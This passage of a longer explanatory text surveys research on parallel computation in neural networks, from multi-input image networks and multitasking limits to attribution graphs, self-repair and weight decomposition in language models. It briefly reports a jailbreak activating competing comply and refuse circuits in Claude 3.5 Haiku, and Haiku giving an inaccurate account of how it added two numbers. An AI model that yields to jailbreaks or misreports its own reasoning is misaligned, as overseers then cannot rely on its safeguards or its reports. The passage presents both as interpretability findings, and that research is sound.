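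Noise can destroy this property. Suppose that a faulty channel replaces 20 per cent of the letters with one of the four chosen at random, that each process is on with a probability of 1/2, and that the observer sees an A. The two processes emit 0 together with a probability of 1/16, so the A is as likely to be genuine (0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05) as to be noise (0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05). If it is genuine, both processes are now off. If it is noise, the observer learns nothing from it, and each process is still on with a probability of 1/2. Averaged over the two cases, each process is on with a probability of 1/4, and both are on with a probability of 1/8. If the processes were independent, the probability that both are on would be 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. They are therefore correlated in the observer's estimate, which can no longer be represented by a separate probability for each process.

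The factored representation uses only one fewer number here, but the difference grows quickly with the number of processes. If each of N processes has three hidden states, the joint representation needs 3ᴺ − 1 numbers and the factored one needs 2N.

### Five hidden processes and 432 tokens

The main experiments used five processes. Three had three hidden states each and emitted one of three symbols. The other two had a structure borrowed from quantum mechanics and emitted one of four symbols. Every combination of symbols had its own token, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. An observer could track each process with two numbers, so the factored representation varies in ten dimensions. The joint representation varies in 242.

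Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 120 numbers to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens. The training data didn't mark the parts, and each token was just a number from 0 to 431.

To see how many dimensions the network used, the researchers counted the fewest directions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its activations. The count was about 100 before training and 11 afterwards. A factored representation should take 10 directions, and a joint one 135. A vector of 120 numbers is too small for a full joint representation, so this comparison alone would be unfair. But networks with a residual stream of 480 numbers, which is more than large enough, also used the factored form.

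To find which directions belonged to which process, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process while keeping those of the other four fixed, and repeated this for each process. The numbers of directions they found for the five processes added up to 14, while all the processes together used 12. These totals would be equal if no two processes shared any directions, so the separation was good but not perfect. The two main directions for each process were nearly at right angles to those for the others, but the weaker directions were not.

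The sorting begins before the first layer. After training, the stored vectors for the 432 tokens varied in only about 12 directions, which grouped the tokens by their hidden symbols. The network learned which tokens shared a symbol from the order of the tokens alone.

In a second set of experiments, the processes formed a chain. Each process after the first changed its rules depending on the symbol that the preceding process emitted. The states of the processes are then correlated, but they still affect each other only through their symbols. Each token reveals all five symbols, so an observer can still update each state separately. The network again used about ten dimensions.

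The third set added noise by replacing between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the tokens at random, which makes a factored representation predict less accurately than a joint one. But at every noise level, the network's representation first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise it stayed close to ten, and with more noise it slowly spread into further dimensions and the network's predictions improved. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring, even when it makes their predictions less accurate. Another possible explanation is that training finds the biggest improvements first, since separate estimates for the five processes provide most of the improvement and the correlations between them provide the rest.

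### Separate states and separate machinery

These experiments show that a network can learn to keep five states separate without being instructed to and without having five parts in its design. They don't show that it has a separate mechanism for each state. The same units could update all five, as in the theoretical constructions for computing in superposition, or each state could have its own units and attention heads. Shai and colleagues take the early sorting of the tokens as a sign that the network uses the separate directions throughout its layers. This is plausible, but they did not report changing one state inside the network and checking that the other four were unaffected.

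The task itself may also explain some of the result. The probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A transformer's final scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. In the experiments without noise, the correct scores for all 432 tokens therefore depend on only 12 numbers, two for each process with three symbols and three for each process with four. Regardless of what happens in earlier layers, a network that predicts well needs little more than 12 directions after its last layer, where Shai and colleagues made most of their measurements. They also point out that in their task the state of each process corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next symbol. This makes it hard to tell whether a network is keeping track of a state or preparing a prediction.

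A transformer also doesn't turn the state at one position into the state at the next, since it has no feedback within a forward pass. The same paper contains a smaller experiment with recurrent networks, where each state develops from the previous one. A simple recurrent network with 32 units used about ten dimensions, and weighted sums of its activations gave the states of all five processes. With 64 units it used about 16, which is further from the factored prediction but still far below the joint one. These networks come closer than the transformer to running five lasting processes, although again nobody intervened on one state to test the effect on the others.

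### Several unrelated images in one pass

Researchers working on a more practical problem had already studied how separate computations divide up a network's units. A group of networks that vote on the answer is usually more reliable than one network, but takes several times as much computation. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, tried to fit the group into a single network. Earlier research had found that engineers can delete 70 to 80 per cent of a network's connections without making it less accurate, which suggested that one network had room for three or four smaller ones.

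One image classifier took several images at once, joined together at the first layer, and had a separate set of outputs for each image. The layers in between were unchanged, so the network grew by only 0.03 per cent. During training, the images in a group were chosen independently, so the features of one image did not help to classify another, and mixing them had no benefit. After training, the network received the same image in every position, and its answers were averaged.

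Havasi and colleagues tested how far the computations had separated by keeping one image fixed, changing the other, and measuring how much the input to each unit varied. Almost every unit responded to only one image, whether the network was given two images or three. This measurement is very close to the test of independence, and it clearly shows that the computations ran side by side through 28 layers and hardly affected each other.

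The separation depends on how the network was trained. In a comparison network with one input and several sets of outputs, all the outputs relied on the same features and gave nearly identical answers. Separate computations required both several sets of outputs and unrelated inputs.

Fitting independent subnetworks into one network also depends on spare capacity. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, averaging the answers of three subnetworks gave 82.0 per cent accuracy. An ordinary network scored 79.8 per cent, and four separately trained networks scored 82.7 per cent but took four times as long. Each subnetwork became less accurate as more were added, and the averaged answer was most accurate with two to four. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, a standard 50-layer network did not have room for even two independent subnetworks. Havasi and colleagues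 got better results by giving both inputs the same photograph 60 per cent of the time during training, which allowed the subnetworks to share features. The accuracy of the averaged answer rose to 77.5 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for an ordinary network.

### Inputs that share the same units

Later researchers made the computations use the same units. In *DataMUX*, Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) transformed each input in its own fixed way and combined them into a single vector the size of one input. According to *ConcatPlexer* (2023), each transformation was a random matrix, and a learned component at the end recovered a separate result for each input. Murahari and colleagues reported that a transformer could process up to 40 texts at once without a substantial loss of accuracy, and that this made it 18 times faster.

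In *MIMONets*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023) questioned what this showed about transformers, because none of the language tasks in the test needed attention. Mixing texts causes a problem for attention, which assigns one score to each earlier position. Suppose the first text needs a score of 4 for one position and 0 for another, and the second text needs the reverse. Mixing the texts adds the scores, so both positions get 4, and the information about which position each text needed is lost. Softmax then gives each position half the attention, although each text on its own would have given 98 per cent to one position.

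In their own networks, each input x has a random key a, and the network processes the sum

s = a₁ ⊙ x₁ + a₂ ⊙ x₂

In the version for text, each entry of a key is 1 or −1, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Multiplying s by the first key again recovers x₁, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1. The result also contains x₂ with random signs, which is noise that mostly cancels out when the network adds up many entries. The method is another use of superposition, in which the keys keep the contents of the two inputs in nearly perpendicular directions.

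This would be enough if the network were linear, but nonlinear steps can mix the inputs, as the ReLU did in the two-unit network. For images, Menet and colleagues therefore trained the layers to approximately preserve lengths and angles, and replaced the ReLU with a gentler function. For text, they used a form of attention that can weight each text's values by scores close to that text's own, and proved that the remaining interference shrinks as the vectors gain dimensions.

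The image network was first trained separately for one, two and four images per pass. The table gives its accuracy as a percentage.

| Images per pass | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 83.2 |
| 2 | 96.9 | 82.3 |
| 4 | 95.6 | 78.4 |

An ordinary network of the same type scored 96.8 and 81.6 per cent. The images in a pass are unrelated, so any influence of one image on the answer for another can only be harmful. The high accuracy therefore means that two computations can share the same vectors through most of a deep network with very little interference. With 16 images at once, a smaller version recognised handwritten digits 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 52.9 per cent for DataMUX.

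On two artificial text tasks that require attention, Menet and colleagues' network scored 97 and 99 per cent with two texts, while DataMUX scored 20 and 6 per cent. But only the attention step in this version worked on mixed texts. On five harder tasks, a wide, single-layer version averaged 60.9 per cent with one text and 57.5 per cent with four. The average fell to 47.8 per cent when the feedforward block also processed the mixture of four. The design also separates the texts again after every layer, so the results don't show that several texts can stay mixed through a whole transformer.

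To reduce retraining, *RevMUX* (2024) leaves an already trained language model unchanged and adds adapters around it to mix and separate the inputs. *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) applies the same idea to wireless devices, where several tasks share both the computation and the radio transmission.

All these networks resemble the server that processes 32 conversations in a batch, except that they have to learn to keep the inputs apart. But their computations have unrelated inputs and separate outputs, whereas two trains of thought about the same situation would share many features.

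### Two tasks that share their hidden units

Problems start when tasks share features. Suppose a network is shown the name of a colour printed in coloured ink, such as RED in green. It has two inputs, the word and the ink colour, and two outputs, speaking and pressing a button. It learns all four combinations, one at a time: reading the word aloud, naming the ink aloud, pressing the button for the word and pressing the button for the ink. Can it read the word aloud and press the button for the ink at the same time?

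In this example, 1 stands for red, −1 stands for green, and every connection has a weight of 1. The network also receives an instruction that turns on the hidden units and outputs for the tasks it has to perform.

In the first design, one group of hidden units represents the word and another represents the ink, and both groups connect to both outputs. This works for a single task. When the task is to read the word aloud, the instruction turns on the word group and the speech output, which receives 1 and produces "red". The word group also sends 1 to the button output, but this has no effect because that output is off. When the instruction calls for both tasks, it turns on both groups and both outputs, so each output receives signals about both the word and the ink.

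In the second design, each of the four tasks has its own group of hidden units. The instruction turns on the group that connects the word to speech and the group that connects the ink to the button, and leaves the other two off.

| Hidden units | Speech receives | Button receives |
|---|---|---|
| Two shared groups | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Four dedicated groups | 1 | −1 |

The network can do both tasks with dedicated groups, but with shared groups the signals cancel and it can do neither. If the word had named the colour of its ink, the shared network would also have given the right answers, so the interference would have been easy to miss.

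Samuel Feng and colleagues in 2014, and Sebastian Musslick and colleagues in the following years, simulated this conflict in larger networks. In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017), Petri, Musslick and colleagues derived a general measure of how many tasks a network can perform at once. They draw a point for each kind of input and each kind of output, and a line for each task, connecting its input to its output. Two tasks conflict if they have the same input or the same output. They also conflict if a third task connects the input of one to the output of the other, because that task's connections can carry the wrong signal. The network's capacity is the number of tasks in the largest set with no conflicts.

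If the network in the example learns only to read words aloud and to press the button for the ink, its capacity is two. If it then learns to name the ink aloud, its capacity drops to one, because the new task connects the old ones by sharing an output with word reading and an input with button pressing. A network with ten inputs and ten outputs has a capacity of ten if it learns ten separate tasks, but a capacity of one if it learns all 100 combinations.

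Petri and colleagues tested the measure on 480 small networks, each trained on between 4 and 30 tasks. They treated two tasks' average activity patterns as shared if their correlation was above 0.8. The capacity they calculated from these patterns almost exactly matched the largest number of tasks the network could perform at once with an average accuracy above 90 per cent. They could therefore predict how many tasks a network could do at once from its activity on each task alone.

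Petri and colleagues fixed some of the weights so that tasks with the same input would have similar patterns in the hidden layer. They found that this sharing limits a network in the way the theory predicts, which supports the measure. Because they built the sharing in, the experiment doesn't show that networks would share units without those fixed weights.

A bigger network can run more tasks together, but the gain is much smaller when the tasks are not chosen to be compatible. Suppose that each task conflicts with five others. Then at least a sixth of all the tasks can run together if someone chooses them carefully, which is about 167 of 1,000 tasks and 16,667 of 100,000. But the tasks that need doing at the same time are not usually chosen this way. Among 20 tasks picked at random from 1,000, about one of the 190 pairs conflicts on average. With 100,000 tasks, about 200 random tasks produce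 the same average number of conflicts. A hundred times as many tasks therefore allows only about ten times as many random ones to run together. This rough calculation agrees with the main theoretical result of Petri and colleagues, that the maximum grows in proportion to the size of the network but the number to expect in an unpredictable environment grows much more slowly.

Petri and colleagues think shared representations may explain why people can walk and talk at the same time but can't plan a shopping list while doing long sums in their heads. They suggest that the mechanism of control limits people to one demanding task at a time because such tasks share representations and would otherwise interfere with each other. The usual account is that demanding tasks compete for a central mechanism with limited capacity. Petri and colleagues' account makes Minsky's complaint about interconnected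 networks more precise. Whether a network can do two things at once depends on which two things they are and on what it has learned to share between them.

### Why networks share anyway

Although sharing is restrictive, *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) explains that shared representations let a network learn faster and generalise better. In the example, a network that has learned to recognise printed words in order to read them aloud already has most of what it needs to respond to them by pressing a button. With a dedicated group for each task, it would have to learn to recognise words twice. Networks also tend to learn structure that tasks have in common, even when the training isn't designed to produce this.

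Both papers describe a trade-off between learning quickly and doing several things at once, and the training method affects the outcome. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) reports the same trade-off in deep image networks with more complex tasks. Training on one task at a time led to different representations from training on several simultaneously, so the researchers could control whether tasks shared representations by choosing how to train the network. They also designed an algorithm that chooses between the two kinds of training based on the penalty for doing tasks one after another.

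A difference in training helps to reconcile the limits on multitasking with the success of the multi-image networks. Havasi and colleagues and Menet and colleagues trained their networks on several inputs at once from the start, so any interference between inputs increased the loss, and training reduced that interference. When a network is trained on only one task at a time, interference between tasks doesn't affect the loss. The ability to run two computations together is partly learned, and most training does little to develop it.

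### Modules that nobody asked for

Even without that pressure, a network might form modules. In 2020, Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for them in the weights of networks trained on small images. They searched for groups of units with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest of the network. After training and the removal of weak connections, the networks were more modular in this sense than untrained ones, and often more so than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

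This is only indirect evidence of internal structure. Bowman and Su's small example showed that we cannot tell from a wiring diagram whether a component keeps its behaviour. Grouping units would also miss the separate computations in Menet and colleagues' networks, because those computations use the same units in different directions.

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looked for modules by their function instead. The method keeps a trained network's weights fixed and learns a mask that switches individual weights on or off. Training the mask on one part of a task leaves on the weights that part needs, and comparing the masks for different parts shows how much they overlap. The researchers found that common networks often learn the same function again in different weights when they could reuse a module. This duplication is wasteful, but by the reasoning of Petri and colleagues, it could help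 a network perform the function twice at the same time.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) gives some idea of when tasks get separate machinery. It studied attention layers that learn several independent prediction tasks at once. For each task, the layer must infer a numerical relationship from examples in its input and apply it to a new case. When there are at least two attention heads per task, training gives each task its own pair of heads. When there are fewer than two per task, but more than two in total, some heads work on several tasks at once, and the layer's predictions are still close to those that separate pairs would make.

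## Tracing parallel paths in large language models

Researchers have no known set of hidden processes in a large language model to compare their results with, so they have to split its computation into parts themselves and then find out how much the parts affect each other. They can split the activations on one prompt and trace them to the next token, or split the weights into mechanisms that the model uses on only some inputs.

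### Drawing an attribution graph

Individual units are a poor basis for explaining a network because many respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead uses learned features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "the word 'digital'" or "a number ending in 6". Its method produces an attribution graph, a map of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

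1. They train a replacement for the model's feedforward blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, turns on if a weighted sum passes a threshold, and contributes to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. Training rewards the features for matching the original blocks and penalises them for being on. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, they trained 30 million features, of which about 235 are on at each token.
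2. They correct the replacement for the chosen prompt. At every layer they add back whatever the features missed, as an "error node" that nobody can interpret, and they keep the attention fractions that the original model computed. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original output.
3. They draw the connections. The number on a connection is the activation of the source feature times the weight between the two features. If two features with activations of 2 and 3 connect to a third with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 1.0 and −0.6, so its total input is 0.4.
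4. They prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To estimate each point's influence on the output, they ignore signs, scale the connections into each point so that they sum to one, multiply along every path and add up the paths. If the output takes 0.6 of its input from A and 0.4 from B, and A takes half of its input from B, the influence of B is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Dropping the least influential points typically removes nine tenths of them and about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
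5. They group features with similar roles by hand and test the groups in the original model. Usually they reverse the sign of a group's activations and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, and the original model may work differently. In Haiku, the features reproduce the feedforward blocks with an error of about 22 per cent. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the uncorrected replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half the test prompts. The graphs also leave out why the model attends to one position rather than another, which is sometimes the entire explanation for its answer. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, for example, the graph traced the answer to the letter "B" but did not explain how the model identified B as correct.

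Features that write to many layers can also make a path look shorter than it is. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement model with separate features for each layer showed a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version put all of those features in the first layer. A direct connection in a graph may therefore represent several steps in the model.

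*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Haiku and estimates that it gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The cases described are successes, so they can show that a kind of path exists but not how common it is. The tools announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let other researchers draw such graphs for popular open models.

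### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku can answer "36+59=" with 95 without writing out any steps. The graph shows one path that estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision.

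The model needs at least one intermediate step, such as the lookup step, between reading the digits and representing their sum. Without one, a feature's input would be a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that turned on for both sums equal to 5 would therefore also turn on for at least one of the other two.

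When the researchers suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened, while the path for size stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The pattern is not perfect, because suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of 92, which would have matched the last digit of 6 + 6. Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

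The two paths thus have separable states and specific effects, and they come close to passing the test of independence. They are more independent than the steps of the school method, where the tens depend on a carried digit. (When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method.) But the researchers kept the attention fractions fixed during these interventions, so they would have missed any influence that one path has on the other through attention.

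The paths fail the test of persistence because they run through some of the layers at a single position and end when they merge into one answer. The lookup feature is not specific to one sum, or even to sums in general. It also turned on in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication, 1995, comes from adding 36 to a year ending in 9. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

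### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first work out that the state is Texas, or could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both in Haiku. On the longer path, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Together these promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features.

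Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, so the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

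These experiments are good evidence that "Texas" and "name a capital" are separate contents, which the model computes in parallel and then combines. They are much weaker evidence about the two-step path and the shortcut. Both paths begin with Dallas and end with Austin, so suppressing either end affects both, and none of these interventions changed the shortcut alone. In the California experiment, the Dallas features stayed on. If the shortcut works in the model as it does in the graph, it was still promoting Austin, and the path through the state outweighed it. But the researchers chose how strongly to activate California, so we can't infer from this which path matters more in an ordinary run. The shortcut may also be a longer chain that the cross-layer features have compressed.

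### Rhyme words before the line

The third case extends over several tokens. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Changing these features at any other position did not affect the last word. In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. The planned word also affects the words before it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which leads into a comparison with a rabbit. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems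 they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the replacement lacks the right features.

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" can be changed separately, and each has a specific effect. However, the same rhyming features activate both, and they compete for one place in the line. It is less clear whether they persist. The planning features are active only at the line break, so the plan apparently lasts for the rest of the line as stored content in the key-value cache rather than as activity that keeps developing. The model has two candidate thoughts at the line break if thoughts are counted by content, but there is little reason to count two if thoughts are counted as episodes.

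### One answer and several ends

Lindsey and colleagues found several paths active on almost every prompt they investigated. When Haiku names the sport Michael Jordan plays, one path leads from his name to basketball, and another leads from the word "sport" to sports in general. These paths carry different information but contribute to the same answer, as the paths for 36 + 59 do.

Other paths compete. In a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse, the researchers found one circuit that promoted complying with the request and another that promoted refusing. These opposing effects don't show that the circuits have opposing aims, because a single weight can also promote one word over another, and nobody would say that it has an aim. A process with an aim of its own should keep working towards a result and adjust when something gets in the way.

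The planned rhyme comes closest to this, because the model chooses earlier words to fit the word planned for the end of the line. But the features for "rabbit" don't choose those words. They are active at the line break, and the rest of the model uses them to write a line that fits. If anything here pursues a goal, it is the model's writing as a whole, and "rabbit" is part of the content of its plan. So finding several paths to an answer, or even to different answers, is not enough to show that a model contains several agents or trains of thought.

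### Components that compensate

Tests by intervention assume that researchers can remove one part of a network and see what it was doing. This is harder when other parts respond to the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model with that layer's output on unrelated prompts. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and some feedforward blocks that had been working against the answer did so less. Most other attention layers hardly changed, and the paper concludes that layers are fairly loosely coupled.

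*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that models from several families compensated for the removal of single attention heads. The compensation was incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

It seems natural to think of the responding components as backups that switch on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are doing what they always do. Their models had to judge whether statements were true, and each statement had a twin that differed only in the fact asserted. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons gradually, where a dose of 1 means their normal activation, −1 means their activation on the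 twin, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much other components downstream contributed to the right answer, and fitted the rule

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is how strongly the component responds to them. Suppose a component has an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −3. It contributes −2 at the normal dose, which counts against the right answer, but 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1. To someone who compared only the normal model with the altered one, the component would seem to start compensating for the change, although its response to the core neurons is the same at every dose.

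Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52, which makes them counterweights, and positive for 16. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two doses in between reasonably well. The proportions of negative and positive values partly reflect the choice of components, because Ahmad and colleagues selected ones that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Their claim to have found the single explanation for compensation goes well beyond their evidence, which covers one kind of judgement and a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

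If they are right, most of these components fail the test of independence even when nobody has removed anything. To pass, a component would need a γ of zero, which would mean that its contribution does not depend on the core neurons. The result also makes the size of an effect hard to interpret. A path that supplies much of an answer may seem unimportant when researchers delete it, because the components that counteract it weaken at the same time.

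### Several tasks in one prompt

The paths for addition and for the state capital each serve one task, but a prompt can also contain examples of several tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed sums whose answers were written in numerals, English, French and Spanish, with 20 examples of each, and then asked for 91 + 83. Meta's Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52, 22, 13 and 11 per cent. Other prompts mixed examples of copying the first of two numbers, copying the second and adding them. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B also gave appreciable probabilities to the answers for at least two tasks in each mixture.

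These probabilities all come from a single forward pass, so they are not an average over runs that each did one task. In that pass, the model computed several answers, or at least enough of each to rank it far above other numbers. A model can do this without being trained on prompts that mix tasks. Xiong and colleagues trained a small model to pick out one of eight characters, with only one task in each training prompt. When they then gave it a prompt with equal numbers of examples of two tasks, it assigned about half the probability to each answer.

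They describe the result roughly as

P(output) ≈ the sum of P(output given the task) × P(task)

over all the tasks. This also explains why the model still gives one answer. Suppose that numerals and English words are equally probable for 91 + 83. If the software chooses "one" as the first token, the answer can no longer be in numerals, and every later token will almost certainly continue in English. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse". They point to another group's decoding method, which blends token embeddings to produce several continuations from one pass, as a possible way to keep the alternatives going.

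The tasks look less separate inside the model than they do in its list of answers. Earlier work had found "task vectors", activation vectors that represent the task a model has inferred from its examples. In Llama-3 8B, the vector for a mixed prompt lay between those for the individual tasks, and its position depended on the proportion of examples from each task. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors made the model give probability to both tasks' answers, but it also raised the probability of irrelevant ones, so averaging only partly explains the model's behavior.

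This may be one computation with a mixed instruction. For the sums in four languages, the model could work out 174 once and express it in four ways. That would fit Lindsey and colleagues' finding that they could change the language of Haiku's answer without changing its meaning. To show that the tasks are separate processes, someone would have to disturb the computation for one answer and find that the others hardly change. The tasks cannot be fully independent at the output, because the probabilities have to add up to one. They also compete for the same output, which is a conflict by Petri and colleagues' measure, and the model avoids this conflict only until it has to choose a token.

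### Splitting the weights

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it makes sense to look for them there. Parameter decomposition aims to find parts of the weights that the model uses on some inputs and does not need on others.

A small version of the rose and steak network illustrates the idea. Suppose that the look of a rose is (1, 1) and the look of a steak is (1, −1), and that the weights form a matrix with the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1). The rose then produces the smell (2, 4) and the steak produces (6, 2). Every weight takes part in both. But the matrix is the sum of two others:

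| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Rose part | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Steak part | (3, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Sum | (4, −2) | (3, 1) |

The steak part produces (0, 0) when given the look of a rose, so we could delete any fraction of it without changing the rose's smell. We could instead split the matrix into its left and right columns, which also add up to the original. But the network needs both columns for either object, so this decomposition is worse.

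Each part in the example is a rank-one matrix, so it reads a single direction in the input and writes a single direction in the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes the parts of real models in the same way and adds a number that indicates when each part is active.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, the first method in this line. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, keeps only the most important ones, and trains the components so that the important ones alone reproduce the network's output. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method takes a lot of compute. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same aims but works with rank-one parts of individual weight matrices. A second network learns to predict which parts matter for an input, and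 the method checks the prediction by removing random amounts of the other parts.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods can recover known mechanisms in toy models, even when the mechanisms share units. The paper's version has four requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, each input should use as few parts as possible, each part should be simple, and the model should give the same output when any combination of unused parts is removed. Under the last requirement, parts that cancel each other count as used. If one part adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result by 5. The method searches for combinations whose removal changes the output instead of relying on random removals.

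Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 9,972 parts that were ever meaningfully active, the model used an average of 205 at each token, or about 2 per cent. Many of the parts in the attention layers spanned several heads, which suggests that heads are not the natural units of attention. The researchers also used their understanding of some parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

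The method trains the parts to be used rarely, so it is less impressive that only a few are in use. A better test is to switch on only those parts, and the model then predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition also withstood only a limited search for harmful combinations of supposedly unused parts. The KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities moved from the original ones and is zero if they are identical, was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues think that complete resistance would not be desirable, but the large change after longer searches leaves some doubt about which parts the model really uses. Whether such a decomposition is unique is a separate question.

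Even a perfect decomposition of this kind would mainly show that different inputs use different parts. Many of the 205 parts in use at one token feed into each other, so they are not 205 separate processes. The removal test covers only the parts that the model is *not* using, so it can't show whether two groups of parts in use at the same time run independently. Testing that requires the kind of intervention that separated the two paths for addition.

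*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by looking only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. It reports that decomposition of full models had recently reached 28 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Kimi K3 has about 100,000 times as many parameters.

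## Swapping and removing what a language model holds in mind

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights, but Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic divided a model's activations instead. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they separated the contents that Claude could put into words from everything else, then changed those contents and observed which of its abilities were affected. They took the idea for this division from a theory of human consciousness.

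### Many processors and one workspace

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors for tasks such as vision, language and movement. These processors work in parallel and largely in isolation, and people are unaware of most of what they do. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The workspace can hold only a little at once, so information competes to enter it. If the theory is right, the brain runs many separate processes, and a single thought is whatever occupies the workspace at the moment.

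In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the first contribution to Anthropic's *External commentary* on the paper, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, add that entry into the workspace is sudden. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, the activity it causes either amplifies itself and spreads through many brain circuits, a process they call ignition, or quickly dies away. Activity from a stimulus exactly at the threshold can spread on some trials and die away on others.

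Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that plays a similar role in Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### The Jacobian lens

People can usually report what they are conscious of, so the researchers began with contents that Claude is poised to report. A small change to the residual stream at one layer and position alters the final vectors at that position and all later ones. The rates of change form a Jacobian, like the table used to study disturbances near a fixed point. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and took the average:

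J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) / ∂(vector at this layer and position t)

The average covers all the texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final vectors into vocabulary scores gives one direction for each token. Moving the vector along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

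Averaging removes effects that depend on the particular text. Suppose a change raises the score of "spider" at a rate of 3 in one text and lowers it at the same rate in another. The average is zero, so the change does not generally dispose the model to output "spider". A change with rates of 3, 2 and 1 in three texts averages 2, so it does generally dispose the model to output that word.

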